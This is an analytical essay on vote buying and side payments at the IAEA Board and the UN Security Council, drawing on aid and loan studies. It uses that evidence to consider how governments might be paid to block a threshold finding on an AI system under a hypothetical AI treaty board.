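# Vote buying and side payments in international bodies that rule on contested findings

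## International bodies that vote on disputed technical findings

Vote buying in an international body means offering a government a benefit, such as aid, a loan or a trade concession, on condition that it votes a certain way, abstains or stays away. The benefit counts as a side payment because it has nothing to do with the merits of the question. Much of the research on vote buying concerns openly political decisions, such as sanctions or the use of force, but some bodies vote on questions of fact. At the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear watchdog of the United Nations, inspectors supply the evidence, but only the governments on the board vote, by a show of hands, on whether a country has broken its obligation to account for nuclear material.

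Under a treaty on artificial intelligence, governments could likewise vote on whether an AI system has become capable enough to require a halt. Such a vote would produce a threshold finding, a formal decision that something has crossed a defined limit. No body appears to have that power yet, so evidence on how money and pressure influence votes has to come from older institutions, mainly the IAEA and the UN Security Council.

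### From inspection report to vote

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, under arrangements known as safeguards. Under Article XII of the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, the inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who heads the staff and must pass the report on to the Board of Governors, a committee of 35 member states. The Board then calls on the state to put right any non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred", and reports the matter to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. "It" refers to the Board, so the agency has no formal finding until enough governments vote for one, however good the inspectors' measurements are.

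The Statute protects inspectors from outside influence better than it protects the governors who vote. Each member promises not to seek to influence the Director General and staff in their duties, so a state that pressured an inspector would break the treaty. No parallel clause covers the governors, who sit as representatives of their governments, and no clause was written to stop a state from offering a governor's government a cheap loan in return for a vote.

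The Board voted twice before reporting Iran to the Security Council, although the text of Article XII suggests that a report follows automatically from a finding of non-compliance. In June 2025 it found Iran in non-compliance over uranium traces at undeclared sites, which the agency had spent years investigating. It did not pass the resolution sending the matter to the Council until 9 September 2026, after a war. The vote was 23 to three with eight abstentions, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Anyone who wanted to stop the process therefore had two chances to gather votes over the same technical dispute, and would have a third at the Council, where Russia and China can veto any action.

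Under the IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors*, each governor has one vote and most decisions need a majority of those "present and voting", which excludes governors who abstain. A tie defeats the proposal. A few matters need two thirds, among them the budget, the appointment of the Director General and the reopening of a question within four months of a vote on it. A finding of non-compliance needs only a simple majority, although the Board could decide, also by simple majority, to require two thirds.

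Two of the Board's procedures would help a vote buyer. The Board votes by show of hands, or by roll call if a governor asks for one, so everyone in the room can see whether a government kept a bargain. It also meets in private unless it decides otherwise, so outsiders depend on what diplomats choose to tell them, which is how the press learned the September 2026 tally.

### Who holds the seats

Each year the outgoing IAEA Board designates members for 13 of the 35 seats. It chooses the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, then the most advanced member from any of eight world regions not represented among those ten. The General Conference, in which every member state sits, elects the other 22 for two-year terms. Twenty of those 22 cannot immediately run again for the same category of seat.

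The designated group hardly changes. Mayhew (2026), in *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, a history of the Board drawn from the agency's archives, quotes the United States describing the designated seats of the late 1960s as "11 de facto permanent members". Many elected members wait a long time between turns. When Pakistan pressed for more seats in the 1970s, it calculated an average gap of over nine years for states in Africa and in the Middle East and South Asia, compared with less than six years elsewhere. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2026) counts 12 members of the agency that belong to no regional group and so cannot sit on the Board.

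The Security Council has 15 members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members. The General Assembly elects the other ten by a two-thirds vote for two-year terms, five of them each year, and a retiring member cannot run for immediate re-election. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, reproduced in the United Nations' *Voting System*, a resolution needs nine yes votes and, on non-procedural matters, no veto from a permanent member. Because the required number of yes votes is fixed regardless of how many members vote, an elected member's abstention has the same effect as a no vote.

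By long practice, a permanent member of the Security Council can veto a resolution only by voting no, not by abstaining. *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*, a commentary on Council procedure, notes that Resolution 2504 passed in 2020 with a yes vote from only one of the five permanent members. It also describes the drafting of the Charter, when the Council was to have 11 seats. The American and Soviet papers proposed a simple majority, but British negotiators objected that the five permanent members would then need only one more vote, leaving the elected members with very little influence. The drafters settled on seven votes. Today, seven of the ten elected members acting together can block a resolution that all five permanent members support. The permanent members therefore need the votes of at least four elected members, which gives them a reason to pay for those votes.

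### Why small bodies with rotating seats attract buyers

A government can lobby much of a small board with a few phone calls. Before the International Atomic Energy Agency's Board of Governors voted on Iran in November 2024, the Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called his counterparts in Brazil, South Africa, Bangladesh, Algeria, Burkina Faso and Pakistan in a single day to warn them against a Western resolution, Iran International reported. Nothing in that account suggests that he offered money, but the six calls reached more than a sixth of the Board, and a government with something to offer could make the same calls.

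Because seats rotate, a state that serves for two years and then waits nine has only a short time to sell its vote, and a buyer has no need to keep paying once another state takes the seat. The value of a vote also depends on events. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, point out that some elected members happen to serve in a year of crisis and others in a quiet one, so luck largely decides how much a vote is worth. They also note that states run expensive campaigns for these seats. This might mean that states expect to gain from them, but it might equally mean that they want information or influence over the agenda.

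One reasonable argument is that the votes of elected members of the UN Security Council are not worth buying. Kuziemko and Werker cite Barry O'Neill's calculation of each member's power using the Shapley-Shubik index. The index measures how often a member would turn a losing coalition into a winning one if members joined one by one, across every possible order. By this measure, each permanent member holds 19.6 percent of the power, almost entirely because of its veto, and each elected member holds less than 0.2 percent.

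Two things weaken the argument, at least as a guide to other bodies. First, the IAEA Board has no veto and its 35 members have equal votes, so the index gives each of them one thirty-fifth, or 2.9 percent, at least fourteen times the share of an elected member of the Council. Second, the index treats every order of joining as equally likely, but most governments' positions are known well before the meeting. Once the permanent members have decided that none of them will use the veto, the result depends on the elected ten, particularly the swing members, whose positions are still open and whose votes could decide the matter. A buyer would be paying for that swing position, which an average over all possible orderings does not measure.

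### AI in late 2026

AI diplomacy had not produced a voting body by late November 2026. At a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", with independent oversight, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that he described existing protections as fragmented and asked governments to begin discussions as a first step. The summit did not aim to produce a treaty or binding rules. Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”*, a Romanian report drawing on AFP, adds that the UN's technology envoy wants the framework to help each country develop its own ways to evaluate AI, which suggests that countries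 would make separate judgements rather than rely on a single international finding.

Most proposals that include a vote come from outside government. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants to halt work towards superintelligence, has published two designs that differ sharply in who decides.

Under *Article III* of MIRI's draft treaty for an International Superintelligence Agency, an Executive Council of 15 would have five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for members serving two-year terms. Each member would have one vote, and the text includes no veto. Most decisions, including approval of a surprise inspection, would take a majority, while appointing or recalling the Director-General would take two thirds. The provision closest to a threshold finding concerns limits on training compute, the number of arithmetic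 operations (FLOP) used to build a model. If delay would be dangerous, the Director-General could change those limits at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Members would have 24 hours to reach consensus, after which a majority of those present and voting would decide. Opponents of an emergency tightening would therefore only have to deny it a majority.

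The other design gives the decision to two governments. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition under an Executive Council of the United States and China, which could later admit others. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. They argue for few deciders because an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer parties have to consent. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) specifies unanimous consensus between the two. Such a body has no swing members, and either government can block any decision. In the conference version, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) concede that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist.

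The blocking coalition, meaning a group of members large enough to stop a decision, varies a good deal between these bodies even when every member votes:

| Body | Seats | To adopt a decision | Smallest blocking coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | 5 permanent, 10 elected | 9 yes votes and no veto | 1 permanent member, or 7 elected members |
| IAEA Board | 13 designated, 22 elected | Majority of yes and no votes | 18 |
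| Proposed International Superintelligence Agency | 5 designated, 10 elected | Majority of yes and no votes | 8 |
| Proposed US–China council | 2 | Unanimity | 1 |

Under both MIRI designs, governments vote on compute rather than on what an AI system can do. Inspectors can estimate compute by counting chips and checking their use. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous capability, and that better algorithms and data get more out of the same compute every year. Tracking the danger itself would eventually require someone to judge capability directly, from test results that experts may interpret differently. Disagreements over those results would be much more like the IAEA's disputes over uranium traces than like a count of chips.

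### An imagined AI board with 35 seats

Suppose a treaty created an AI board modeled on the IAEA's. Thirteen seats go to the states most advanced in AI, with some allowance for region. All member states elect the other 22 for two-year terms and cannot re-elect them immediately. A technical staff tests AI systems, and its Director General, who has no vote, presents the results. The 35 governments then decide whether a system has crossed the capability threshold. If they find that it has, a halt follows. Initially, the board decides by a simple majority of members present and voting, as under the IAEA's rule, and no state has a veto.

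When all 35 governors on the IAEA board vote, 18 votes are enough to adopt or defeat a finding. If eight abstain, only 27 votes count and 14 are enough. The board also needs two thirds of its governors, or 24, for a quorum, so twelve who stay away can prevent any vote.

The imagined board differs from the IAEA in who would want to block it. Guterres warned in Bridgetown that the capacity to weaponise AI lies with two countries and a limited number of companies. A government whose own industry faced a halt would very likely hold one of the designated seats, and it would have far more to offer than most states that come before the IAEA. Many of the elected members would struggle to check the staff's tests themselves. Mediafax cites a UN figure of about 500 AI incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. A government that cannot assess the evidence itself may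 find it easier to sell its vote, though this is a guess about motives that nobody has yet been able to observe.

A board that copied the IAEA's voting rules would also let the state facing the halt cast one of the 35 votes. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some Security Council decisions, but the IAEA's rules have no such requirement.

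## What counts as buying a vote

A conditional offer of a side payment counts as vote buying even if the government refuses it, but the purchase succeeds only if the vote would otherwise have been different. Proving a successful purchase means identifying a buyer, a benefit unrelated to the merits, a condition and a changed vote. Aid records and trade announcements often reveal the buyer and the benefit. Diplomats usually set the condition in private, which makes it harder to prove, and nobody can observe how the government would have voted without the benefit.

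Legal scholars define vote buying slightly differently. *International Vote Buying* (Lockwood 2013) covers exchanges of something valuable for a vote or decision that concerns the wider community of states. This includes the $50 million Russia offered Nauru in 2009 for recognising Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia, although recognising a state is not strictly a vote. *Vote-Trading in International Institutions* (Eldar 2008) also includes threats to withhold a benefit, such as aid, from a government that votes the wrong way. It is clearer to call such threats retaliation, because a government that gives in to one only keeps what it already had, rather than gaining something as a vote seller does.

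Several other practices can influence a vote, or appear to:

| Practice | What the voting government gets | Is there a condition before the vote? |
|---|---|---|
| Vote buying | Aid, a loan, trade terms or another side payment | Yes |
| Vote trading | Support on another question | Yes |
| Persuasion | Evidence and arguments | No |
| Reward after the event | A benefit it was not promised | No |
| Retaliation | A cost, threatened or imposed | Only if there is a threat |
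| Bribery of a delegate | Nothing, as the delegate keeps the money | Yes |

Vote trading can come close to vote buying when the vote given in return releases money. According to Eldar, the United States helped China obtain World Bank loans in 1994 by abstaining when the bank voted on them, and in return China abstained on a Security Council resolution authorising intervention in Haiti. Eldar classes exchanges of votes between institutions as vote trading, or logrolling. But China also gained loans, so the deal was at least partly vote buying.

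It can also be difficult to say which benefits are unrelated to the merits. The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, created a fund to help developing countries comply. The fund encouraged poorer countries to join, but it paid for what the treaty required. Lockwood finds a closer resemblance to vote buying when the money comes from outside a treaty. When the vote is on a fact, fewer payments can be related to the merits. Whether an AI system has crossed a capability threshold does not depend on what a halt would cost anyone. Money to cover those costs would therefore be a side payment if only governments that voted yes could receive it. It would not buy votes if every member could receive it regardless of how it voted.

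### Five invented cases

Suppose the 35-member AI board is about to vote on a system built in State A. Everyone expects 18 votes for a threshold finding and 17 against, with State B, an elected member, among the 18.

State A offers State B a loan for a new port if State B votes no. This is vote buying, and it succeeds if State B changes its vote. If State B had already secretly decided to vote no, State A has wasted its money. The case is harder to classify if State A announces the loan a month before the meeting and never mentions the vote. Lockwood notes that domestic bribery law in most countries accepts an implicit understanding, provided that there really was an exchange. The same test makes sense for governments, although the timing of a loan alone does not prove an understanding.

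Suppose State B votes no because it doubts the test results, and a year later State A doubles its aid to State B without having promised to. The increase is a reward, and it cannot have changed the vote unless State B expected it. But if State A rewards its supporters after every vote, other governments will come to expect the money, and that expectation can work as an unstated condition. In domestic law, France and Germany treat some payments made after an official act as bribery, while the United States treats a reward for an official act as a lesser offence than a payment intended to influence one.

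State A could instead pay State B to abstain. Under a present-and-voting rule, which counts only yes and no votes, the result would be 17 to 17 and the finding would fail, so State B would have sold the decisive vote without voting against the evidence.

Paying State B to be absent would have the same effect on the count, and if State A paid enough governments to stay away, the board would lack a quorum. State A could also easily verify that State B was absent, even if a secret ballot would have hidden its vote.

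In the last case, companies in State B buy advanced chips under an export licence from State A. State A leaves the licence in place, and State B votes no. These facts don't show that State A bought the vote. If State A had threatened to revoke the licence, that would be retaliation, though Eldar would call it vote buying because State B would keep the licence in exchange for its vote. If the licence had been about to expire and State A had offered to renew it in return for the vote, that would be vote buying under either definition. Classifying the case requires knowing what would have happened to the licence if there had been no vote, and State A may be the only one that knows.

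### What international law forbids

International law contains hardly any rules against one state paying another for its vote. Neither the UN Charter nor the rules of procedure of the Security Council and the General Assembly mention the practice. Lockwood found no general rule against either buying or selling votes. She adds that no group of states has ever campaigned for one, perhaps because rich and poor states both have an interest in keeping the practice legal.

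The rules on coercion do not fill the gap. In its 1970 declaration on friendly relations between states, the General Assembly condemned using economic and political measures to coerce a state into giving up the free exercise of its sovereign rights. The declaration is not binding, and Lockwood doubts that vote buying would count as coercion under it. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties binds its parties, but its relevant articles concern a state's consent to a treaty. Article 52 makes a treaty void if a state obtained it by the threat or use of force, and Article 50 lets a state contest its own consent if another negotiating state corrupted its representative. Neither article would stop a government from threatening to cut aid over a vote on a board. Eldar notes that a state with no legal duty to provide aid may lawfully threaten to withdraw it.

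Anti-corruption treaties are aimed at individuals. The 2003 UN Convention against Corruption refers to the "illicit acquisition of personal wealth", and Lockwood found nothing in the mainstream legal literature to suggest that it applies to states as such. It would be bribery for State A to give State B's ambassador $10,000 for a vote, but the convention would not apply if State A paid $10 million into State B's treasury for the same vote.

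A lawyer might instead appeal to general principles. States must carry out their obligations in good faith, but the International Court of Justice held in 1988 that good faith does not create an obligation where none exists. The doctrine of abuse of rights is somewhat more promising. It applies when a state uses a right for a purpose other than the one it was created for and thereby injures another state. But according to Lockwood, states do not agree on what international votes are for, and no prominent international court has ruled on the question. The drafters of an AI treaty could strengthen the argument considerably by stating that members must vote only on the evidence.

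In its advisory opinion *Conditions of Admission of a State to Membership in the United Nations* (1948), the International Court of Justice held, by nine votes to six, that a member that accepts that a candidate meets the Charter's conditions may not make its yes vote depend on the admission of other states. That rules out one kind of vote trading, at least where the Charter lists the only conditions that count. The same reasoning might apply to a treaty that listed the only grounds for a threshold finding. It would help little against secret deals, however, because the court was considering a condition that a member attached to its vote openly.

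Some organisations have their own written rules. Under the World Health Organization (WHO) code of conduct for electing its Director-General, member states should not give or accept benefits in exchange for supporting a candidate. In 2001 the International Whaling Commission affirmed that countries should be free to decide their policies without undue interference or coercion, but Lockwood saw no sign that this had changed how its members voted.

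### Whether a government may sell its vote

Eldar argues that the available evidence does not justify measures against vote buying or vote trading. The core of his case is an argument about compensation:

1. When each country has one vote, a government that barely cares about a question has as much say as one with a great deal at stake.
2. If the government with more at stake pays the other for its vote, both expect to be better off, or they would not agree to the deal.
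3. On some questions, such as trade rules, governments are entitled to vote in their own interest, so selling a vote breaches no duty to other countries.
4. There is no reason to assume that such deals usually cost other countries more than the buyer and seller gain.
5. Vote buying on these questions should therefore be presumed to do more good than harm.

Eldar's claim about costs to other countries is too weak to support the conclusion. It comes from Michael and Levis Kochin, who found no reason in principle to expect the losses to exceed the gains on average, but that does not show that the gains are larger. Money is also an unreliable measure of how much a government cares, because a poor government may accept a sum that a rich one would hardly notice.

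Eldar himself qualifies the claim that both sides gain. If governments that oppose a proposal expect others to sell their votes, each may accept a low price for fear of ending up with nothing. At the World Trade Organization's talks in Doha in 2001, wealthy countries used offers and threats to break up a group of 14 developing countries. The offers appear to have become less valuable as members left, until India was alone. These deals were not simply voluntary trades, though Eldar does not conclude that they were unfair, since the group may have been asking for too much.

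The argument against selling votes starts from the premise that a member of a small body exercises power on behalf of others. Under Article 24 of the UN Charter, for instance, the Security Council acts on behalf of all UN members. Anyone who holds such power must use it for the purpose it was given for, so a judge may not sell a judgment, even to the party that deserves to win. If a government on the Council is in the same position, it may not sell its vote. Lockwood quotes the legal scholar Pamela Karlan, who argues that a voter in a domestic election, like a juror, "has no right to sell the power entrusted or delegated to her".

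The analogy can be challenged. States have long claimed the freedom to make almost any agreement, and Lockwood doubts that the members of the United Nations form a political community the way citizens do. Governors on the IAEA Board represent their governments, which makes it harder to describe them as judges. The case for the analogy is much stronger where a treaty specifies what members must base their decision on.

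Eldar accepts much of this. He calls the Security Council "a form of public trust" and classes its votes as judgment-decisions, in which members should serve the common good. But he sets aside the argument that selling such a vote is wrong in itself and asks only whether the sale leads to a better decision. He reasons that governments already vote selfishly, so a "benevolent vote-buyer" can improve matters by offering them something in return for supporting a good decision. His examples include the Haiti resolution, which led to the removal of a military regime responsible for grave human rights abuses. Russia dropped its opposition to the resolution, apparently in return for American support for a resolution on peacekeeping in Georgia.

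Lockwood objects that states rarely agree on which outcome is good, and that an argument based only on outcomes leaves out fairness and the institution's legitimacy. The first objection is much weaker when the vote is about a fact, because whether an AI system has crossed a well-defined threshold does not depend on what governments think of the consequences.

### When the vote is about a fact

The compensation argument fails when a vote is about facts rather than preferences. A government may care enormously about avoiding a halt, but that is not evidence of what the AI system can do. If the government has better evidence than the board's staff, it can present that evidence without paying anyone.

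A simple calculation based on Condorcet's jury theorem shows how much bought votes can reduce accuracy. Suppose that an AI system has crossed the threshold and that each of the 35 governments independently has a 60 percent chance of reading the evidence correctly. If all of them vote on what they believe, a majority reaches the right answer about 89 percent of the time. If State A buys five no votes, the finding needs 18 yes votes from the other 30 governments, and the chance of a correct result falls to about 58 percent. These figures are only illustrative, because real governments follow their allies and read the same test reports, so their errors would not be independent.

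The same model can be applied to a benevolent buyer. If another state buys five yes votes, the chance of a correct finding rises to about 98 percent. But if that state is mistaken and the system has not crossed the threshold, the chance of a false finding rises from about 11 percent to 42 percent. Such a buyer improves the result only if it is more reliable than the board.

There is still a case for a benevolent buyer when governments understand the evidence but have a financial reason to ignore it. Suppose three governments are ready to vote no because State A is building data centers for them. A payment that offsets the loss of the data centers could let them afford to vote honestly. However, Eldar says the danger to the common good is greatest when a buyer strongly wants a bad decision and the sellers care little either way. An AI board could easily be in that position, with a powerful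 state facing a halt and many elected members unable to check the tests themselves.

It also matters how precisely the treaty defines the threshold. If the threshold is a score on an agreed test, governments have little to decide except whether the staff ran the test properly. If it is an "unacceptable risk" of catastrophe, they also have to decide how much risk they will accept, which is partly a matter of preference. The compensation argument is somewhat stronger in that case, but it would be better to settle such questions while negotiating the treaty. States that expect to lose from a halt could then bargain openly for compensation that they would receive regardless of how they later vote on the evidence.

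## Aid and loans to elected members of the Security Council

Aid and loans appear in public accounts, so researchers can check whether a country receives more of them while it has a vote on the UN Security Council. A state's seat premium is the extra aid or lending it receives while it sits on a body, however it votes. Much of the statistical evidence on vote buying at the Council comes from attempts to measure this premium and work out what donors are paying for.

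### Aid before, during and after a term

Kuziemko and Werker collected figures on US economic and military aid from 1946 to 2001 for developing countries in the UN, leaving out China because it is a permanent member of the Council. This gave them 5,425 observations, each covering one country in one year. They built a similar dataset for aid from UN agencies, starting in 1960.

Kuziemko and Werker found that a country's US aid rises by 59 percent and its UN aid by 8 percent when it serves on the Council. They compared each country with itself in other years, allowing for worldwide changes in aid and for trends within each region. Members receive more than four times as much US aid as non-members, but that comparison would be misleading because regional powers such as Brazil serve more often than small states and may attract more aid anyway.

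Both averages are imprecise. The 59 percent figure is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, which means that if membership made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least that strong up to one time in ten. The 8 percent figure is smaller than its standard error, so it is not evidence that UN aid rises for the average member.

Kuziemko and Werker estimate that a typical developing country gained $16 million a year in aid from the United States and $1 million from the UN while on the Council, in mid-1990s prices. In years when the Council was especially prominent, the figures were $45 million and $8 million. The US figures match the percentage increases applied to average US aid of about $26 million per country. A few very large recipients raise that average, so most members probably gained less.

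### Need, standing or votes

Two innocent explanations could account for the extra aid. A seat might help a poor country draw attention to its needs. Or a country's international standing might be rising, which would help it win both a seat and more aid.

Kuziemko and Werker found that US aid to a country was at its usual level in the year before its election, then about 52 percent above that level in the election year, 55 percent above it in the first year of the term and 104 percent above it in the second. In the two years after the term, aid was 22 and 16 percent above the usual level, but neither difference was statistically significant. If the country's rising standing were the cause, aid should start to climb before the election and stay high after the term.

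The ban on immediate re-election makes this pattern more informative, because members must leave the Council regardless of what is happening to their economies or diplomacy. If a country had received more aid because its standing had permanently risen, or because a donor had learned of a real need, there would be little reason for the aid to fall as soon as its term ended.

The increase in the election year is a little hard to explain as vote buying. The General Assembly votes only about three months before the new members take their seats, so for most of that year no one knows for certain who will win. But candidates often declare themselves long in advance, and a donor might want to be on good terms with a future member before its term begins.

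Kuziemko and Werker's best test compares members that happened to serve in crisis years with those that served in quieter ones. They sorted years into three groups by the number of *New York Times* articles that mentioned both the United Nations and the Security Council. Members received no extra US aid in the years with the least coverage and nearly 170 percent more in the years with the most. In the middle group the increase was about 54 percent, but it was not statistically significant. If members received more aid only because their standing was rising, they should have received it in quiet years too.

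The result hardly changes when Kuziemko and Werker compare members only with countries from the same region in the same year. When they leave out 1990 and 1991, the years of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and the Gulf War, the increase in important years is still about 133 percent, but it is significant only at the 10 percent level.

The idea that a seat makes a country's needs more visible is harder to dismiss. A crisis draws reporters and diplomats to the Council, so a member's problems may also get the most attention then, and that attention may fade once the member leaves.

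Kuziemko and Werker's breakdown of UN aid by agency offers some evidence against the idea that donors were responding to visible need. If they were, several agencies should have given members more aid in important years, but only UNICEF, the UN children's agency, gave significantly more, by about 63 percent. Every head of UNICEF since 1947 had been American, and Kuziemko and Werker suggest that the United States used the agency as a second channel for influence.

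The UNICEF result is weak evidence. Kuziemko and Werker estimated 15 effects, one for each of five agencies in each of three kinds of year, and only this one was significant at the 5 percent level. In 15 independent tests, chance alone would produce at least one such result more than half the time.

UNICEF also rejected the suggestion. *Security Council Seat Tied to Aid* (Lynch, 2006), a Washington Post report, quotes a spokesman who said the agency always bases funding on indicators of children's health. He attributed an increase for Congo to a 2003 peace accord that gave aid workers better access. The accord may well explain Congo's increase, but it can't explain the statistical result, because the data end in 2001.

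### New recipients and existing ones

The estimated seat premium depends heavily on how the calculation treats countries that received no US aid. Kuziemko and Werker used logarithms, which turn equal percentage changes into equal steps. Zero has no logarithm, so they entered a year without aid as $1. A country that goes from no aid to $1 million then counts as having doubled its aid about twenty times, and a few such countries can raise the average greatly.

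They checked this in an appendix. When they drop the years without aid, the increase in important years falls from nearly 170 percent to about 40 percent. When they keep those years but count zero aid as roughly $22,000, the increase is about 86 percent. Both results are statistically significant, so there is good evidence of a premium in important years, but a country that already receives US aid should expect an increase far smaller than 170 percent.

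Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2009), in *Selling Out on the UN Security Council*, reached a similar conclusion from the same aid figures. Countries already receiving aid got modestly more during their terms, and much of the overall increase went to countries that had received nothing before.

Another result in the appendix is hard to explain by vote buying. When years without aid are excluded, members serving in quiet years received about 41 percent less US aid than usual, a statistically significant drop. A donor with no votes to buy would have no reason to give extra aid, but no obvious reason to cut it either. Since members gained aid in busier years and lost it in quiet ones, a seat may have brought very little extra aid on average to a country that was already receiving it.

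### Paying for a seat and paying for a vote

Even a large and certain seat premium would not prove that anyone bought a vote. The donor may have attached no condition. It might let the member vote as it likes and be paying for inside information, or for the member's turn as Council president, which brings some control over the agenda.

The size of the seat premium is a poor guide to how many votes a donor bought. Suppose State A gives every elected member an extra $16 million a year regardless of how it votes. The premium would be clear, but no member would have a financial reason to change its vote. If State A instead paid one member $100 million for a single vote and gave the others nothing, it would have bought a vote, but the average premium across the ten elected members would be only $10 million.

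Peter Burleigh, acting US ambassador to the UN in 1998 and 1999, told Lynch he was not aware of the United States actively shaping aid around upcoming votes. Thomas Pickering, ambassador during the Gulf War, said that aid usually followed need, but that Council membership might tip the balance for a country already under consideration. Both men had an interest in defending their own conduct, but if Pickering was right, Council members would receive more aid even without a deal for their votes. Kuziemko told Lynch that she and Werker had found no "smoking gun", only a pattern "very consistent with vote buying".

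Some benefits of a seat may not involve money. Smith and Vreeland (2023), in *UN Security Council membership*, argue that elected members win the attention and protection of the great powers and are therefore less likely to be attacked. A powerful country could offer protection in return for votes, or it might simply take more interest in a government it meets at the Council every week.

Comparing aid with members' votes is a better test of vote buying. If a donor pays for votes, members that vote against it should receive less than members that vote with it. If it pays for access or responds to visible need, both groups should receive more.

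### More money for members that agreed with the United States

Dreher, Lang and colleagues carried out this test in *Bilateral or Multilateral?*. They recorded 36,550 votes on 2,530 proposed resolutions between 1946 and 2015, including 230 vetoed drafts and 41 that failed for lack of votes, which were the hardest to find and led them to search the UN's archives in Geneva.

They then divided elected members into those that agreed with the United States on every vote in a given year and those that disagreed at least once. Even one disagreement is a meaningful difference because the Council adopts many resolutions unanimously, and in about half of all cases a member cast no vote against the United States all year.

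They compared both groups with countries outside the Council, allowing for lasting differences between countries, worldwide changes from year to year, population and income. They looked at US aid and at loans from two institutions in which the United States has the largest share of the votes. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments in financial difficulty, and the World Bank finances development. The percentages below come from Dreher and colleagues' main regressions, which begin in 1960:

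| Change while on the Council | US aid | IMF loans | World Bank loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All elected members | +18% | +7%, not significant | +30% |
| Agreed with the US on every vote | +42% | +51% | +51% |
| Disagreed at least once | +1%, not significant | −20%, not significant | +16%, not significant |
| Probability of so large a gap between the two groups by chance | 3.7% | 0.8% | 13.2% |

The results for US aid and IMF loans are consistent with the United States rewarding agreement. IMF loans show no clear increase for elected members overall, only for those that always agreed. The World Bank result is more ambiguous. Members that disagreed may also have received somewhat more, and the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance, so the Bank may have favoured members in general.

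The percentages for loans, including the 51 percent, combine a greater chance of receiving a loan with a larger amount for countries that received one, so they do not measure the increase in a typical loan. Countries had IMF programs in only about a third of the years studied, and Dreher and colleagues kept the other years in the analysis by adding one to every figure before taking logarithms.

Dreher and colleagues controlled for how often each country had agreed with the United States in the General Assembly the year before, because friends of the United States might vote with it and receive its money without any connection between the two. With this control, the increases for members that always agreed with the United States in the Council were 33 percent for US aid, 56 percent for IMF loans and 51 percent for World Bank loans. They also found that the association came from votes on important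 resolutions, which is more consistent with vote buying than with general friendship.

A further check covered two lenders over which the United States has much less influence, the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development and the Islamic Development Bank. Members that agreed with the United States did not borrow more from either. If these members had become better borrowers or had needed more money, the two banks might have lent them more as well.

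These checks leave one serious alternative explanation, a change in a government's foreign policy. A new leader who wants better relations with Washington might start voting with the United States and also get American aid and IMF loans more easily, without any deal over votes. General Assembly votes from the previous year would not reflect a sudden change, and there is no reason to expect the Islamic Development Bank to respond to it.

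Romania may be an example. It often supported resolutions against Iraq after the invasion of Kuwait, and it received sizable IMF loans. An IMF spokesman told Lynch that the loans had more to do with Romania's turn to the West after the Soviet collapse. That turn could also explain its votes.

Dreher and colleagues acknowledge they cannot rule out such hidden causes, especially of voting behaviour. They also use annual totals, which do not show whether the money came before or after the vote. In one of their examples, the Council authorised force against Iraq on 29 November 1990. According to a member of the US Congress, the administration unblocked a $140 million World Bank loan to China immediately afterwards. That timing would fit either a purchase or a reward that had not been promised.

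### Why a government might pay through the IMF or the World Bank

Dreher and colleagues also tried to explain why some money comes directly from the United States and some through international lenders. They call their answer the "dirty-work" hypothesis:

1. American voters and politicians can easily see which governments receive US aid.
2. Extra aid to a friendly government attracts little criticism, but opponents can attack a president who pays an unfriendly one.
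3. Outsiders find it much harder to tell who was behind a decision by the IMF or the World Bank.
4. A president who wants an unfriendly government's vote will therefore prefer to pay through those institutions.

The United States cannot order a loan on its own, because both institutions formally decide by majority. But their boards usually work by consensus, and managers tend to shape proposals in advance to avoid American opposition. The United States has reason to use this influence sparingly, because if it intervened too often, the institutions would lose the reputation for independence that makes them useful for hiding its role.

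To test the hypothesis, Dreher and colleagues separated countries that had received US aid in the years before joining the Council from those that had not. Among earlier recipients, members that always voted with the United States received more US aid but no significant increase in loans. Among countries without earlier aid, members that voted this way received no increase in US aid, but their IMF loans grew by more than 200 percent and their World Bank loans by more than 150 percent. These loan figures rest on a small share of countries, because the United States gave aid in about 80 percent of the cases studied.

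Dreher and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured friendliness by votes in the General Assembly instead. Always agreeing with the United States on the Council was associated with about 100 percent more IMF lending for the least friendly countries, and with no increase for the friendliest.

Individual cases fit the pattern loosely. US aid to Paraguay, a Cold War ally, nearly doubled when it joined the Council in 1968. US aid to Ecuador fell when it served in 1991 and 1992 under a president critical of the United States, but its World Bank loans had risen from $45 million in 1989 to $213 million in 1990, the year before its term began. US aid to Jordan more than doubled in 2014, when it took its seat, but Jordan was also coping with refugees from the war in Syria, which would have been a good reason for aid whether or not it held a seat.

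The IMF's lending to Tanzania, which served on the Security Council in 1975 and 1976, can be explained in more than one way. Lynch describes University of Chicago research that treated Tanzania as a client of the IMF. According to that research, Tanzania received its first IMF loans, of more than $10 million, after it began campaigning for a seat, and it voted with the Fund's most influential members throughout 1975. In 1976 it took a more independent line on Angola and East Timor, and the IMF declined to pay out a further $10 million. The IMF replied that it had made the loans because of the oil crisis.

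Dreher and colleagues consider the IMF loan too small to matter and point instead to US aid, which rose from $38 million to $116 million when Tanzania joined the Council. They count Tanzania as a friendly country that the United States could pay openly. Both accounts involve payment for support but differ on who paid.

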